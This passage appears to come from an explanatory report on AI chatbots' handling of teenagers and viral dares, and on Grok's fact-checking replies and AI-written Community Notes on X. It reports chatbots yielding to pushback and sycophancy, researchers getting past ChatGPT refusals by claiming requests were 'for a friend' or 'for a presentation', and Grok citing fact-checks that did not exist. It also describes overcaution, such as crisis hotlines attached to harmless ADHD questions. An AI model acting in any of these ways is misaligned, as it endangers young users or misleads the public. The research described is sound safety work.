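In March 2026, OpenAI released six policies for other developers, including one on "Dangerous activities and challenges". OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that each policy is a written prompt for a model that classifies content. Developers can use the policies to screen messages as they arrive or to review users' posts afterwards. According to OpenAI, even experienced teams struggle to turn a general aim into a precise rule, and a vague rule can let harmful material through or block far too much. The company calls the policies a starting point and says they do not guarantee safety.

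Suppose a 14-year-old boy, whose account gives his real age, asks ChatGPT what the penny challenge is. These rules allow ChatGPT to explain it. But the dare has essentially one step, so anyone who learns what it is also learns how to do it, and a strict ban on instructions would rule out any explanation. In a sensible answer, ChatGPT would explain what happens when metal bridges the prongs, leave out anything that would make the stunt easier or more spectacular, and ask whether he or a friend is thinking of trying it.

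If he asks for a new version with a different object and a funnier script, the assistant should decline because writing one would facilitate the dare. Under the December principles, it should also offer a safer alternative. He could film a lemon battery or a balloon picking up scraps of paper. The rules described here do not settle whether the assistant should help him fake the dare by plugging nothing in and adding sparks with editing software. Making that video would endanger nobody, but a viewer who thinks the sparks are real may copy what they see. An assistant could reasonably help if the finished video shows how he did the trick.

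Perhaps he has already filmed the stunt and wants a caption and hashtags. This request breaks the usage policy most plainly, because a caption is meant to promote the clip and his audience is likely to be other teenagers. The same request from an adult with young followers would break it too, because the rule concerns who receives the promotion. But the assistant usually cannot see who follows an account, and a user can ask for "a funny caption for a video with sparks" without mentioning a dare.

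### Recognising a child

Most of these rules apply only to minors, so they depend on the assistant identifying which users are minors. Alexa had no obvious way to do this, because a smart speaker in a shared room responds to anyone who talks to it.

KORA, a project that tests AI systems for child safety, put models from nine companies through scenarios covering 25 kinds of risk, as Herlin describes in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*. One AI model played the child and another graded the conversation. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. KORA also ran the test with each model told that it was talking to a child of a particular age. Every model improved, by 26 points on average. The gain was 27 points in physical and legal safety and also in online safety, the two areas where dares belong. The models could already answer more carefully but did not do so by default.

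Anthropic's six models had a median score of 75%, compared with 55% for OpenAI's models and 13% for Mistral's. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart. Newer models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's scores rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, and the scores of xAI's Grok fell by about 11 points over three releases.

It is hard to tell from these numbers how models respond to dares. KORA's list of risks groups encouraging a dangerous viral challenge with unauthorised payments, gambling and high-pressure spending. Dangerous stunts also appear in a different category, with violence and weapons. A model could improve its online safety score by becoming stricter about loot boxes (paid lucky dips in video games) without changing its answers about the penny challenge.

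A second study found a similar but limited benefit from telling chatbots the user's age. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and an AI model playing a teenager. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which covers urgent safety problems, health advice, and the relationship between the teenager and the chatbot, but not dares. Without special instructions, the chatbots failed on 43.3% of the safety criteria that applied. With a prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety, they failed on 24.9%.

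The prompt's effect varied widely between kinds of failure. With it, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. When a teenager hinted at suicide, however, the chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases with or without the prompt. For self-harm, the figure was about 75% either way. The prompt changed the role the chatbot played but did little to help it detect a danger that the teenager had not stated outright. Someone planning a dare may also only hint at it, for instance by asking whether a small coin conducts electricity.

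As a rough estimate from these figures, an assistant that recognised 60% of its teenage users and treated the rest as adults would have a failure rate of about 32% across all teenage users (0.6 × 24.9 + 0.4 × 43.3). It would achieve only three-fifths of the possible improvement, however good its rules for teenagers were.

ChatGPT estimates users' ages from signals such as what they discuss and what time of day they use it. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested this for its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as a young teenager might, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They wrote about middle-school homework, locker combinations and needing lifts from their parents, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved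 any of the accounts to its version for teenagers.

OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get some extra protection, though less than in the teenage version. By that account the testers stopped too early. But the company had promised in December 2025 to default to the under-18 experience when it was not confident of someone's age, and an account whose owner claims to be 13 would seem to qualify. Two weeks is also a long time, because a child can hear of a dare at lunch and try it after school.

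### When the teenager insists

A teenager who wants to do a dare may not accept a chatbot's first answer. SAFE-Teen tested the effect of persistence. Whenever a chatbot refused something or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation at that point and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager: accepting the limit, rephrasing the request, or using emotional pressure. Because the copies were identical up to that reply, a consistent difference afterwards can be attributed to how the teenager responded.

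Without the teen-aware prompt, failures rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on three boundaries when users pushed back: diagnosing mental illness, advising on medication and helping with substance misuse. More than 80% of the chatbots got worse. When users turned down outside help, over 90% of the chatbots became more likely to encourage emotional dependence.

We can only guess whether chatbots would give in the same way over a stunt with a plug. The evidence applies more directly to dares that involve swallowing medicine, such as the Benadryl challenge, because these are a form of substance misuse. Mock and colleagues tested the models through the interfaces that developers use, so their results don't reflect any additional safeguards in the finished apps.

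Researchers in an earlier test used much simpler ways to get past a chatbot's refusals. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was suicidal, one was preoccupied with her weight, and one wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that the group then sent the 60 prompts from these conversations through the developer interface (API) 20 times each. CCDH classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming the information was "for a friend" or "for a presentation".

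The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, the chatbot typically warned against the risky activity and then supplied a detailed, personalised plan for it. Unlike Alexa, which passed on the instructions without the warning, ChatGPT included a warning, but its instructions were better than the teenager could easily have found. The warning may have made the answer look responsible, but a user who wants the plan can skip it. Many of the YouTube videos about Blue Whale had the same fault.

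CCDH chose its personas and prompts to look for failures, so 53% is not the share of ordinary teenagers' questions that get a harmful answer. Its test also came before OpenAI introduced parental controls and under-18 principles. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The two groups used different prompts and standards, so it is impossible to calculate an improvement, but the later result is clearly more reassuring.

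Some limits still failed in 2026. The Institute's testers asked for a role-play in which a father and daughter are at a carnival when a shooting starts. ChatGPT said it would keep the violence non-graphic, then narrated the scene in the father's voice. OpenAI's principles prohibit first-person violent role-play for under-18s even when it is non-graphic. ChatGPT did refuse all of the Institute's requests for romantic and sexual role-play. A model can evidently be strict on one subject and lax on another, so its record on self-harm or sex is weak evidence of how it handles stunts.

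KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 products with their default settings for ages 10 to 12 and 13 to 17, and graded 47% of 1,144 conversations as failing. The best predictor of an app's safety was whether it resisted sycophancy, the tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of truth or safety. This makes sense for dares, because a child who announces a reckless plan is hoping for approval, which a sycophantic app gives.

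KORA found the apps' filters, policies and parental controls middling, but it found more serious problems in the conversations. Seven of the 11 apps, for example, gave a child advice on building a closer relationship with a man in his twenties. Most handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse and hate speech well but did worse when the danger was subtle. Apps made for schools were safer than general assistants and companions.

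The sample for each risk is small. KORA ran four conversations per app on each of 26 risks, so the category that includes viral challenges had 44 conversations across all 11 apps. Only some of these can have involved a dare, because the category also covers spending and gambling. The conversations were short, in English and set in the United States. KORA acknowledges that its AI child may not talk as real children do, and that a low score indicates a risk but does not prove that any child was harmed.

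### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a set of protections and features that switch on for accounts the company knows or believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) had listed "risky viral challenges" among the subjects on which younger users get stronger safeguards.

The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer and repeated the same prompts after the launch, running more than 4,000 across both rounds. In October it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer something safe. The assessment cites OpenAI's promise, on its help pages, to take extra care with viral challenges, but includes no result for dares.

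Its closest evidence is about how ChatGPT responds when a young user is in danger. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often the answers to those prompts directed users to help.

| What the response did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional to see | 68% | 58% |
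| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in the first row is worrying in the case of a suicidal teenager. Someone about to try a dare is more likely to need a parent or a teacher than a hotline, and ChatGPT improved on that measure. In KORA's test, models that suggested a trusted adult more often also tended to get higher safety scores, and how often they did so accounted for 77% of the variation in scores. Part of that link may come from the marking scheme, because KORA counts failing to send a child to an adult as an error for some risks.

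The Institute found two changes in style that could weaken an explanation of a dare. The mental-health answers were about half as long as before but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matched prompts. ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. Nearly all its responses to the crisis prompts contained at least one before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. Asking "Are you thinking of trying this?" is an easy way to tell a child who is curious about the penny challenge from one who is about to try it.

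Parental alerts attracted the most attention. ChatGPT can notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's if it detects signs of serious risk. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts for between five minutes and an hour, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts take about three hours to link and that much of the testing took place too soon. The Institute checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusion. Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Even if the alerts worked perfectly, they might not help with dares, because they cover suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders.

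OpenAI also disputed the finding on hotlines, telling Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in the crisis resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both claims could be true, because the Institute used a fixed set of prompts while OpenAI counted real conversations, whose number and subjects change from week to week. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figure. The Institute admits that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not have caused the differences it found.

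ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The group also advised OpenAI on the March policies, including the one on challenges. These ties make it hard to dismiss the group's harsh verdict as that of a hostile campaigner.

### Whether refusal should be the goal

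The simplest way to keep an assistant from spreading dares to children would be to have it refuse to discuss them, and many safety tests count a refusal as a pass. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that such tests can rate an answer as safe when it leaves a child worse off.

Researchers interviewed 19 people, many of them social workers, therapists or psychologists, who work with young people in vulnerable situations. Each participant read two or three invented messages from a child, each followed by two replies from real chatbots. The interviewers asked how the participant would have answered, and whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or much the same. Participants favoured replies that made the risk clear, asked about the child's circumstances and guided the child towards a person they could trust. Broadly, they thought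 a chatbot should lead children to human help rather than replace it.

One argument against refusing young people's questions is that many of them find it hard to ask for help at all. A child who types a question has overcome some of that reluctance, and a flat refusal may put them off asking anyone else. Cha and colleagues base this point on earlier research into how young people seek help, not on observations of children using chatbots. They also give the example of an overly strict test that treats "What happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party?" as an inappropriate question, although a teenager with an unconscious friend may urgently need the answer.

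CCDH's results seem to conflict with this position, since its complaint was that ChatGPT's refusals were too easy to get around. The two positions are compatible if the assistant refuses to explain the method but remains willing to discuss the danger. An assistant can decline to help someone hide being drunk at school and still explain how to recognise alcohol poisoning.

For dares, the objection is persuasive when a child asks what the penny challenge is, since a refusal would leave the child to search for it online. It is much weaker when the child wants a script for a new version or hashtags for a clip, because that child is not asking for help and the risk extends to viewers who never took part in the conversation. Refusing those requests may prevent the content from being made or seen. A refusal still works better when the assistant gives a reason and suggests another video idea, because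 an irritated teenager can find a less careful assistant within a minute.

The interviews offer only limited support for any of this. The scenarios concerned abuse, bullying, eating disorders and similar troubles, and each exchange ended after one reply. Participants disagreed about some answers. Cha and colleagues also excluded young people who deliberately try to get round a safety rule, as some might when they want help with a dare.

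Too much caution does harm that can't be measured by counting refusals. In the Institute's test, the experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. A teenager who has seen the same hotline after a dozen harmless questions may no longer read it when it matters. A stern safety warning in every answer about skateboarding would also teach teenagers to skip the warnings.

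Common Sense Media recommends excluding teenagers from ChatGPT for now, which would prevent good explanations as well as bad suggestions like Alexa's. OpenAI compares exclusion to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18, and reports that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The company has an obvious interest in keeping them, but a ban would also be hard to enforce. Teenagers can register as adults, and the Institute's own test suggests that ChatGPT would be slow to notice.

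### Counting attempts

None of these tests measures whether safer answers lead fewer children to try a dare, so that link remains an assumption. KORA, SAFE-Teen and CCDH graded what models wrote to invented children, and the Institute's testers were role-playing. A better score means only that a judge found the answer safer, and in KORA and SAFE-Teen the judge is another AI model.

Testing that assumption directly would be expensive because serious dares are rare. Only 0.3% of the teenagers in TikTok's survey reported trying one they considered very dangerous. If a better assistant could halve that rate, a trial would need about 15,600 teenagers using it and as many using the ordinary one to meet the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The researchers would have to follow all of them for long enough for 0.3% of those using the ordinary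 assistant to try something very dangerous, and rely on them to admit it.

Researchers could start more cheaply with records of real use. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised data on what children ask, which only the companies can now see. Researchers could then count how often children bring up dares and how often the assistant suggested the dare. They could also check whether children want to understand dares, make new ones or promote them.

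## Asking Grok on X whether a post is true

Outsiders cannot see most of what people ask chat assistants, but questions to Grok on X and its answers are public posts. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these exchanges, and in many of them users ask whether something on X is true.

### From a tag to a public reply

A user who doubts a post replies to it with a question that tags Grok, often just "@grok is this true?". Grok draws on the thread and on current discussion on X, then replies to the question, so its answer appears two levels below the original post. People who open the thread may see the answer, but people who scroll past the original post in their feed see no sign of it.

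X introduced the feature on 7 March 2025. For *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from then until 28 May and used Google's AI model Gemma 3 to sort them by what the user wanted.

| What the user wanted | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| General information, such as who is in a picture | 36.6% |
| To check whether a claim is true | 17.8% |
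| An opinion, or support in a debate | 12.5% |
| A joke | 9.9% |
| To have a given post explained, summarised or translated | 4.4% |
| To harass someone | 0.4% |
| Casual chat, image generation and everything else | 18.4% |

Checking a claim and explaining a post are both requests to *explain*, and together they make up 22% of the total. Requests to *remake* something appear under jokes and image generation. No category covers requests to *spread* a post, though a user who asks Grok to settle a debate may mainly want a verdict to show the other side. Harassment makes up only 0.4% of the sample, but that is still nearly 700 posts.

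The figures for the smaller categories are rough. Two research assistants labelled 500 exchanges by hand, and Gemma's labels scored 0.77 against theirs on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The sample also covers only the first three months, when 77% of users tagged Grok just once, many of them probably to try out a new feature.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied the practice over a longer period. They counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another assistant that answers on X, between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots, less than half the share that Bobek and colleagues found. The teams used different definitions, and Bobek and colleagues included all languages, which may explain the gap. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans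 than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans.

### Fast answers, few readers

Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to answer in spring 2025. The median was down to 59 seconds in the sample Wack and Warren (2026) collected in early 2026 for *Fact-check?*. Most of the delay comes before users ask Grok, since the median request to verify a post in Bobek and colleagues' data came six hours after the post went up.

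Few people read Grok's answers. The median reply appeared on users' screens 44 times and got no likes, replies or reposts.

The worked example from the first section suggests that such a reply can do little to slow a clip's spread unless the clip has a small audience. In that example, R is 0.9 and a correction halves the chance that a viewer shares the clip. If 10,000 people see the clip and 44 of them see Grok's reply, R falls to 0.898 and the expected total falls from 10 posts to 9.8. If 44 people still see the reply, the total is 9.98 with 100,000 viewers and 8.3 with 1,000.

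These calculations favor Grok because they assume its reply was there from the start, instead of arriving after six hours. But 44 readers is the median, and a few replies reach far more people. A popular post also attracts many questions, each with its own answer. Fifty replies with 44 different readers each would reach 2,200 people, which is 22% of the audience for a post with 10,000 viewers but only 0.2% for one with a million.

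Grok's answer may matter more to the person who asked. If someone with a large following asks about a rumour and then decides not to repost it, Grok has prevented the kind of broadcast that produces most large cascades. Nobody knows how often this happens, because Bobek and colleagues recorded the questions and answers but not what the askers later shared.

Asking Grok whether a doubtful post is true might also spread the post slightly further. The question and Grok's answer add two replies to the post, and X's feed favours posts that people already react to. This effect would be hard to measure because popular posts attract more questions anyway.

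### How often the answers are right

Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts that users had asked about. In the version they released in February 2026, which covers 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

Wack and Warren cite a later version, from September 2026, with 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between Grok and a human fact-checker shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, but more than half of that change comes from lower agreement among the fact-checkers rather than a better score for Grok. The margin of error on Grok's figure is about seven points either way, so the sample is too small to tell whether a small gap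 remains.

None of these numbers is the share of correct answers. If professionals agree on only six posts in ten, many of the posts must be hard to classify, for instance because they use a true fact to support a misleading conclusion. The tests also used Grok 3, which is now an old model. Even in the February version, the Grok models that the researchers accessed through the developer interface did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was statistically indistinguishable from the human level.

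When users asked both Grok and Perplexity about the same post, the bots gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false. Someone who wants a particular verdict therefore has a fair chance of getting it by asking both. Rewording the question can also change the verdict. The Quint describes an argument over a comparison of two Indian states in which both bots backed the claim, but Perplexity gave a different answer when another user reworded the question. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents Grok contradicting itself about events that were still unfolding.

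A sceptical reader can check an answer only if it shows where it came from. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no basis. Some of the best answers repeat fact-checks that people have already done, which Grok can't do when nobody has checked the claim yet. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) looks at a year of replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok was sometimes accurate and credited the professionals, but at other times it failed to recognise manipulated wartime material.

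### Half the doubted posts were true

People on X ask Grok about posts it judges true about as often as posts it judges false. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", yielding 47,899 queries. They then kept only questions about posts that had started a thread and were still online that August. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these posts and called 51.4% of them true. When mixed answers and refusals are included, Grok called 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed answer on 20% and declined to judge 2%.

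Wack and Warren relied on Grok's own verdicts to determine which posts were true, which is an obvious weakness. They also had Perplexity judge a sample of 600 queries. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgements as the reference gives an overall share of 50.2%, almost the same as using Grok's, even though the bots disagree about some individual posts. Both bots could still make the same mistakes.

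Missing posts could also have skewed the result. About 11.5% of the posts had disappeared by the time the researchers looked, and false posts are probably more likely to disappear. But even if every missing post had been false, about 45% of all the posts would still have been true. Some questions were also insincere, from users who tagged Grok to mock the person who had posted. Leaving those out raises the share of true posts slightly, to 53.2%.

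Posts that drew many questions were false more often, so counting each question separately lowers the true share to 46.9%. The news site Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that users most often ask Grok to check. It treats a large number of questions as a good sign of a viral falsehood or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers, though a single question is a much weaker sign.

A bot that called every post false would correct every false post in this sample, but it would also wrongly discredit an equal number of true ones. This would do harm if, for example, a true post warned about a contaminated medicine. The relevant measure is therefore discernment, which is how well people tell true claims from false ones, rather than how much they believe or doubt claims overall.

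Grok can tell users who doubt a post that it is accurate, but X's other correction system, Community Notes, does not publicly confirm true posts. Volunteers write short corrections, and X shows one under a post once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Volunteers can also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent those notes from appearing publicly. X displayed none of the 2,981 such notes that volunteers wrote on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample.

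### What people believe after reading an AI fact-check

The early evidence on discernment was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label political headlines as true, false or unsure. According to PsyPost, each participant saw 40 headlines, half of them true, and either judged their accuracy or said whether they would share them. Some saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose whether to see them, some saw human fact-checks, and a control group saw none.

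ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not improve people's discernment overall, partly because participants believed a true headline less when ChatGPT had wrongly labelled it false. The model was an early one, but its errors still matter here because a fact-checker that people trust does harm whenever it is wrong about something true, and Grok gets about as many questions about true posts as about false ones.

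Newer results are better. In an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by AI models made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, which didn't happen when they knew it came from Perplexity. Readers on X always know when an answer comes from Grok, so the weaker, partisan result applies there. A correction that one party's supporters discount will do little to counter a rumour circulating mainly among them.

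A 2025 article on the LSE USAPP blog concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misleading posts. In a survey experiment, respondents saw invented social media posts endorsing political statements, most of which were false, with a randomly chosen type of fact-check or none. However, survey respondents have no followers watching and may share more freely on a real platform.

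### Corrections without insults

People who correct strangers on X often get abuse for it, which puts others off trying. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compares 50 replies in which people disputed a false claim in their own words with 50 in which they involved Grok, spread evenly over five subjects such as vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the person making them, compared with none of the Grok corrections.

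The way Caramancion selected the replies probably accounts for much of the difference. A correction entered the sample only if somebody had replied to it. When a user tags Grok, Grok's own answer may count as that reply. A person's correction needs a response from another user, and many of those who respond to a stranger's correction about vaccines are angry. The comparison therefore leaves out human corrections that everyone ignored, which drew no attacks. If asking Grok does turn out to protect people this well, more of them might speak up, and corrections would reach more readers.

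The Grok group also included questions such as "is this true?", which do not accuse anyone of being wrong. Users chose whether to tag Grok, so the two groups may differ in temper and in the threads they joined. The sample of 50 replies is also small. If 5% of Grok corrections drew attacks, a sample of that size would still contain no attacks about one time in thirteen. A fairer test would randomly assign people to correct a claim themselves or through Grok, and count every correction, including those that got no reply.

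### What a displayed note does to reposting

A displayed Community Note appears directly under the post, so everyone who sees the post afterwards can see it. There is fairly strong evidence that notes reduce a post's spread. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies. Slaughter and colleagues measured a 46% drop in reposts after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues put the average reduction in spread at 62% and found that a note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post.

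| | Grok's reply | Displayed note |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Two steps down the thread | Directly under the post |
| When it appears | Within minutes of a question, which typically comes after 6 hours | After a median of 21 hours |
| Who sees it | A median of 44 impressions | Potentially everyone who sees the post from then on |
| Who approves it | Nobody | Raters who usually disagree |

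According to Bobek and colleagues, in 86% of the posts that eventually had a note displayed, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared.

Notes lose most of their effect because they appear late. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it removes about 9% of the total. This figure is rough, since it combines two studies and treats reposts like other engagement. It is still several times the 2% that Grok's reply removed in the example with 10,000 viewers, and unlike Grok's share, it does not shrink as the audience grows.

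Most doubted posts never get a note, though. In Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% of posts had no note of any kind and only 3.3% displayed one. Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts Grok called false and 1.6% of those it called true. Posts with notes are more popular than average, but even allowing for that, notes probably removed only about 1% of the total engagement with the posts Grok called false. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because notes lead authors to delete posts and the researchers could not include deleted posts. Their count therefore misses some of the most successful notes.

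### Whether Grok draws effort away from notes

A note slows a popular post far more than a Grok reply does, so Grok could make matters worse overall if it led volunteers to stop writing notes. A user who already has an answer from Grok may see less reason to request a note, and a volunteer may see less reason to research one.

Two working papers suggest that Grok may be reducing activity on Community Notes, according to Indicator. Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in the number of notes that volunteers proposed. They suspect that assistants replace notes more than they complement them, but say their data do not show that assistants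 caused the drop.

Bobek and colleagues found no sign that Grok and Community Notes compete on individual posts. The number of times users asked Grok about a post did not predict whether it would get a note request or a displayed note, after controlling for the post's popularity, subject and other features. They conclude that the two systems largely run in parallel.

These findings can both be right. If volunteers lost interest after Grok arrived, they would write fewer notes across the whole platform, including on posts that nobody had asked Grok about, and a comparison between posts would not detect the decline. In the projection, however, anything else that changed on X in spring 2025 would look like an effect of Grok. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) examines strain within the programme itself. Roughly 90% of notes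 never appear publicly, as Mantzarlis writes in Indicator, and this must discourage many of the people who write them.

The number of Community Notes written by humans did not keep falling. It stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month from September 2025 to March 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The data begin six months after Grok's arrival, so they cannot show whether the number fell earlier.

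### Notes that AI writes

Questions to Grok now help to produce notes. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes. Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI, the company that runs X and Grok, describe the process. X gives these programs lists of posts that users seem to doubt, based on formal requests for a note and on other signals, such as replies asking Grok whether a post is true. A single such signal is enough to put a post on the longest list, which received about 24,000 posts a day in June 2026. A program researches a post and proposes a note, which volunteers rate like any other. A question to Grok can therefore lead to a note shown to everyone who sees the post, even if only a few dozen people read Grok's answer.

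Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. They used 108,169 ratings from volunteers to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

Raters with moderate views scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties and the AI note won 54% of the rest, which is a real but small preference. X labels AI notes, so the raters knew which were which.

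X nevertheless displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came after the human ones, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, but the difference in how many would qualify for display was not statistically significant.

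The R Street Institute's result looks like the opposite. Over seven months, X displayed 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but the two groups of notes were on different posts. In Li and Bakker's study, where every human note was on a post that users had flagged and the AI writer had chosen, X also displayed 18% of the human notes, twice the human average. Much of the AI writers' apparent advantage may therefore come from working on posts where any decent note is likely to be displayed.

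Among raters who had reservations about a note, 37% said an AI note was unnecessary, compared with 26% for a human note. This often happened because the AI writer had mistaken a joke, satire or an opinion for a factual claim. An AI writer might have taken the original NyQuil chicken picture seriously and added a correction, and readers would have learned about the recipe from it. The program also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and videos, where searching for written sources is less useful.

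Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined. SpaceXAI's program, which uses two versions of Grok, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had received notes only from AI and 30% only from people. If volunteers would have left most of the AI-only posts without notes, the AI writers greatly extended coverage. The company is assessing its own product, but anyone can check its counts against the public data.

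More notes will slow the spread of false posts only if they arrive in time. Half the posts on the longest list were added within about three hours of being posted, and a tenth within nine minutes. In the R Street Institute's data, raters typically still took about six hours to reach a verdict on a note, regardless of who wrote it. If notes appeared after half of a post's engagement instead of four-fifths, the same 46% cut in later engagement would remove 23% of the total instead of 9%. Nobody has yet measured whether the AI notes have had that effect.

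These studies also don't measure how often the AI notes are accurate. Professionals have judged notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be almost always accurate, but people wrote those notes. The evidence on AI notes is that raters like them, and SpaceXAI has trained one of its models to write notes that raters find helpful. A well-written note with a plausible source could please raters of every political view and still be wrong.

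Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all the notes that X displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. If one company's models answer users' questions, draft the notes and supply the research for other note writers, two sources that appear to confirm each other may share the same mistake.

Grok can also repeat a mistake from a note, as it did in October 2025. MSNBC, an American news channel, had broadcast footage of a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. A draft note wrongly described the footage as old, and users took screenshots of the draft before raters had approved it. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that people then accused the channel of manipulation. Grok told users that the video dated from 2017 and cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist. According to *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*,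 Grok had relied on the unapproved draft, which contained no evidence for the date. Schools had made the same error with the police warning about Momo. Requiring raters to approve a note could not stop people from sharing a picture of the draft. Two days later, Grok was giving the right year.

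## False rumours in the first hours after a news event

Assistants are most likely to repeat falsehoods, as Grok did with the protest footage, just after a major event, when people have many questions and reporters have confirmed little.

### Who disarmed the gunman at Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Ahmed al-Ahmed, a Syrian-born Muslim who was passing by, wrestled the gun from one of them, and footage of the struggle spread quickly. That night, a story began to circulate on X that the hero was instead Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional.

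Crabtree does not exist. The name came from a website called The Daily, which someone had registered that same day at an address resembling that of a real Australian outlet. *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a round-up of fact-checks from the European Broadcasting Union, describes the site's "exclusive" hospital interview with Crabtree. The reporter's photograph changed whenever the page reloaded, and the article placed Crabtree's walk on Saturday, although the attack took place on a Sunday.

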